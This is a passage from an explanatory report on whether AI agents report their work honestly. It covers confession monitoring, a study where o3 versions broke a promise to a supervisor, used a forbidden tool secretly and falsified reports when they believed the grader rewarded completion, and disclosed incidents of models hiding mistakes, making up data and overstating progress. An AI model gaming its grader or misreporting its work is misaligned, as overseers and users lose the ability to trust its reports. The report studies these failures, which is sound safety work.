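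Confessions may be especially weak at revealing influences on a model's answer, such as a deadline's effect on an estimate. Barak and colleagues gave monitoring models either another model's confession or its written reasoning. In the tests that measured whether a hint or bias had affected an answer, the monitors often did worse with confessions, though confessions helped in some cases.

OpenAI also found that most missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not detected. An agent whose estimate has moved towards a deadline through anchoring may treat the new figure as correct, so it has nothing to confess. Confessions are better suited to revealing skipped steps and deliberately false claims. OpenAI reports no test with deadlines or budgets, and it presents confessions as a proof of concept that reveals misbehaviour without preventing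 it.

### When honesty depends on the grader

A model that reports honestly during training may have learned to be honest or learned that its grader rewards honesty. Its reports would look the same in both cases until the model believed the grader rewarded something else.

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set of documents said the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

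The copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool. They could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

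The belief about the grader changed the rate by 16 percentage points in the early version and 78 in the late one. In one case, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests. It made the promise and used the tool without telling the user. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

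Højmark and colleagues also used documents about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or the leadership. When the documents instead described a conflict between the preferences of users and the leadership, the models' choices changed much less over the run. It is therefore unlikely that the models simply became more sensitive to anyone's stated preferences.

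These findings could apply to any of the training methods above. A developer might reward an agent for admitting unfinished work, and the agent might learn only that graders check for such admissions in that kind of test. At a company that counts a job as successful when its tests pass by 5 pm, the agent could conclude that completion matters more and go back to overstating its progress. A deadline alone might lead it to the same conclusion, although Højmark and colleagues did not vary deadlines.

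More varied training examples may not solve the problem. A model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will score as well as an honest one, so training won't favour the honest model. Evaluations won't distinguish the two either if the guessing model expects them to reward honesty.

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any of the documents and at 9 percent afterwards, so believing that the grader valued honesty removed most of the dishonest behaviour. Consistent rewards for honesty might therefore help, as long as the agent expects the same standard after training. Barak and colleagues want to include confessions in all of a model's reinforcement learning, which is possible because the judge doesn't need the correct answers. But a model could still learn to be honest in the confession and not in its ordinary report, which has a different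 grader.

The evidence comes from a single run of an older model, mostly on short tasks, and training on the documents may have had other effects. Experiments that trained models to cheat on coding tests provide some independent support. In one coding test, this training increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Rewarding agents for falsely claiming completion might have a similar effect, but these experiments did not test that.

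### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers also write down how they want models to report. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the revision is organised around underlying values, so that models can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises one of these values, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Another value, care, includes doing work that people can rely on.

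Both companies' standards would not allow an agent that has moved only the live tables to report a full migration. Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers this case more specifically than the summary of OpenAI's values does, because under it, Claude should not help with a watered-down version of a task without telling the user. OpenAI wants models to be truthful about what they don't know, and Anthropic wants Claude to express no more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic's wording amounts to the rule r = q, which excludes any bonus for good news.

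Anthropic explicitly asks for honesty about bad news and rules out misleading by selective emphasis. OpenAI's revised Spec treats faithfulness to human intent as its foundation and asks models to strengthen people's ability to make their own choices. A company that says "this should be low risk" presumably cares more about keeping its data than about having its view repeated, so a model that understood the company's intent would report a serious risk. The model might leave that risk out if it mistook the remark for what the company wanted.

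Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Reporting under a deadline can be difficult because an agent may be right to cut the job down but would still be wrong to leave the cut out of its report.

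These documents describe aims. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters, says that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that the company is exploring new training methods. OpenAI had already built tests of how well its models follow the earlier version. Guo and Wolfe (2026) call that version a "north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

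AI agents sometimes misreport their work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, describes them as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. OpenAI selected these cases, so they don't show how often such behaviour occurs. In the sample of real coding sessions, 37 percent of agents' reports contained at least one unfaithful claim, but the study didn't test whether a written standard or any of these training methods would lower that figure.
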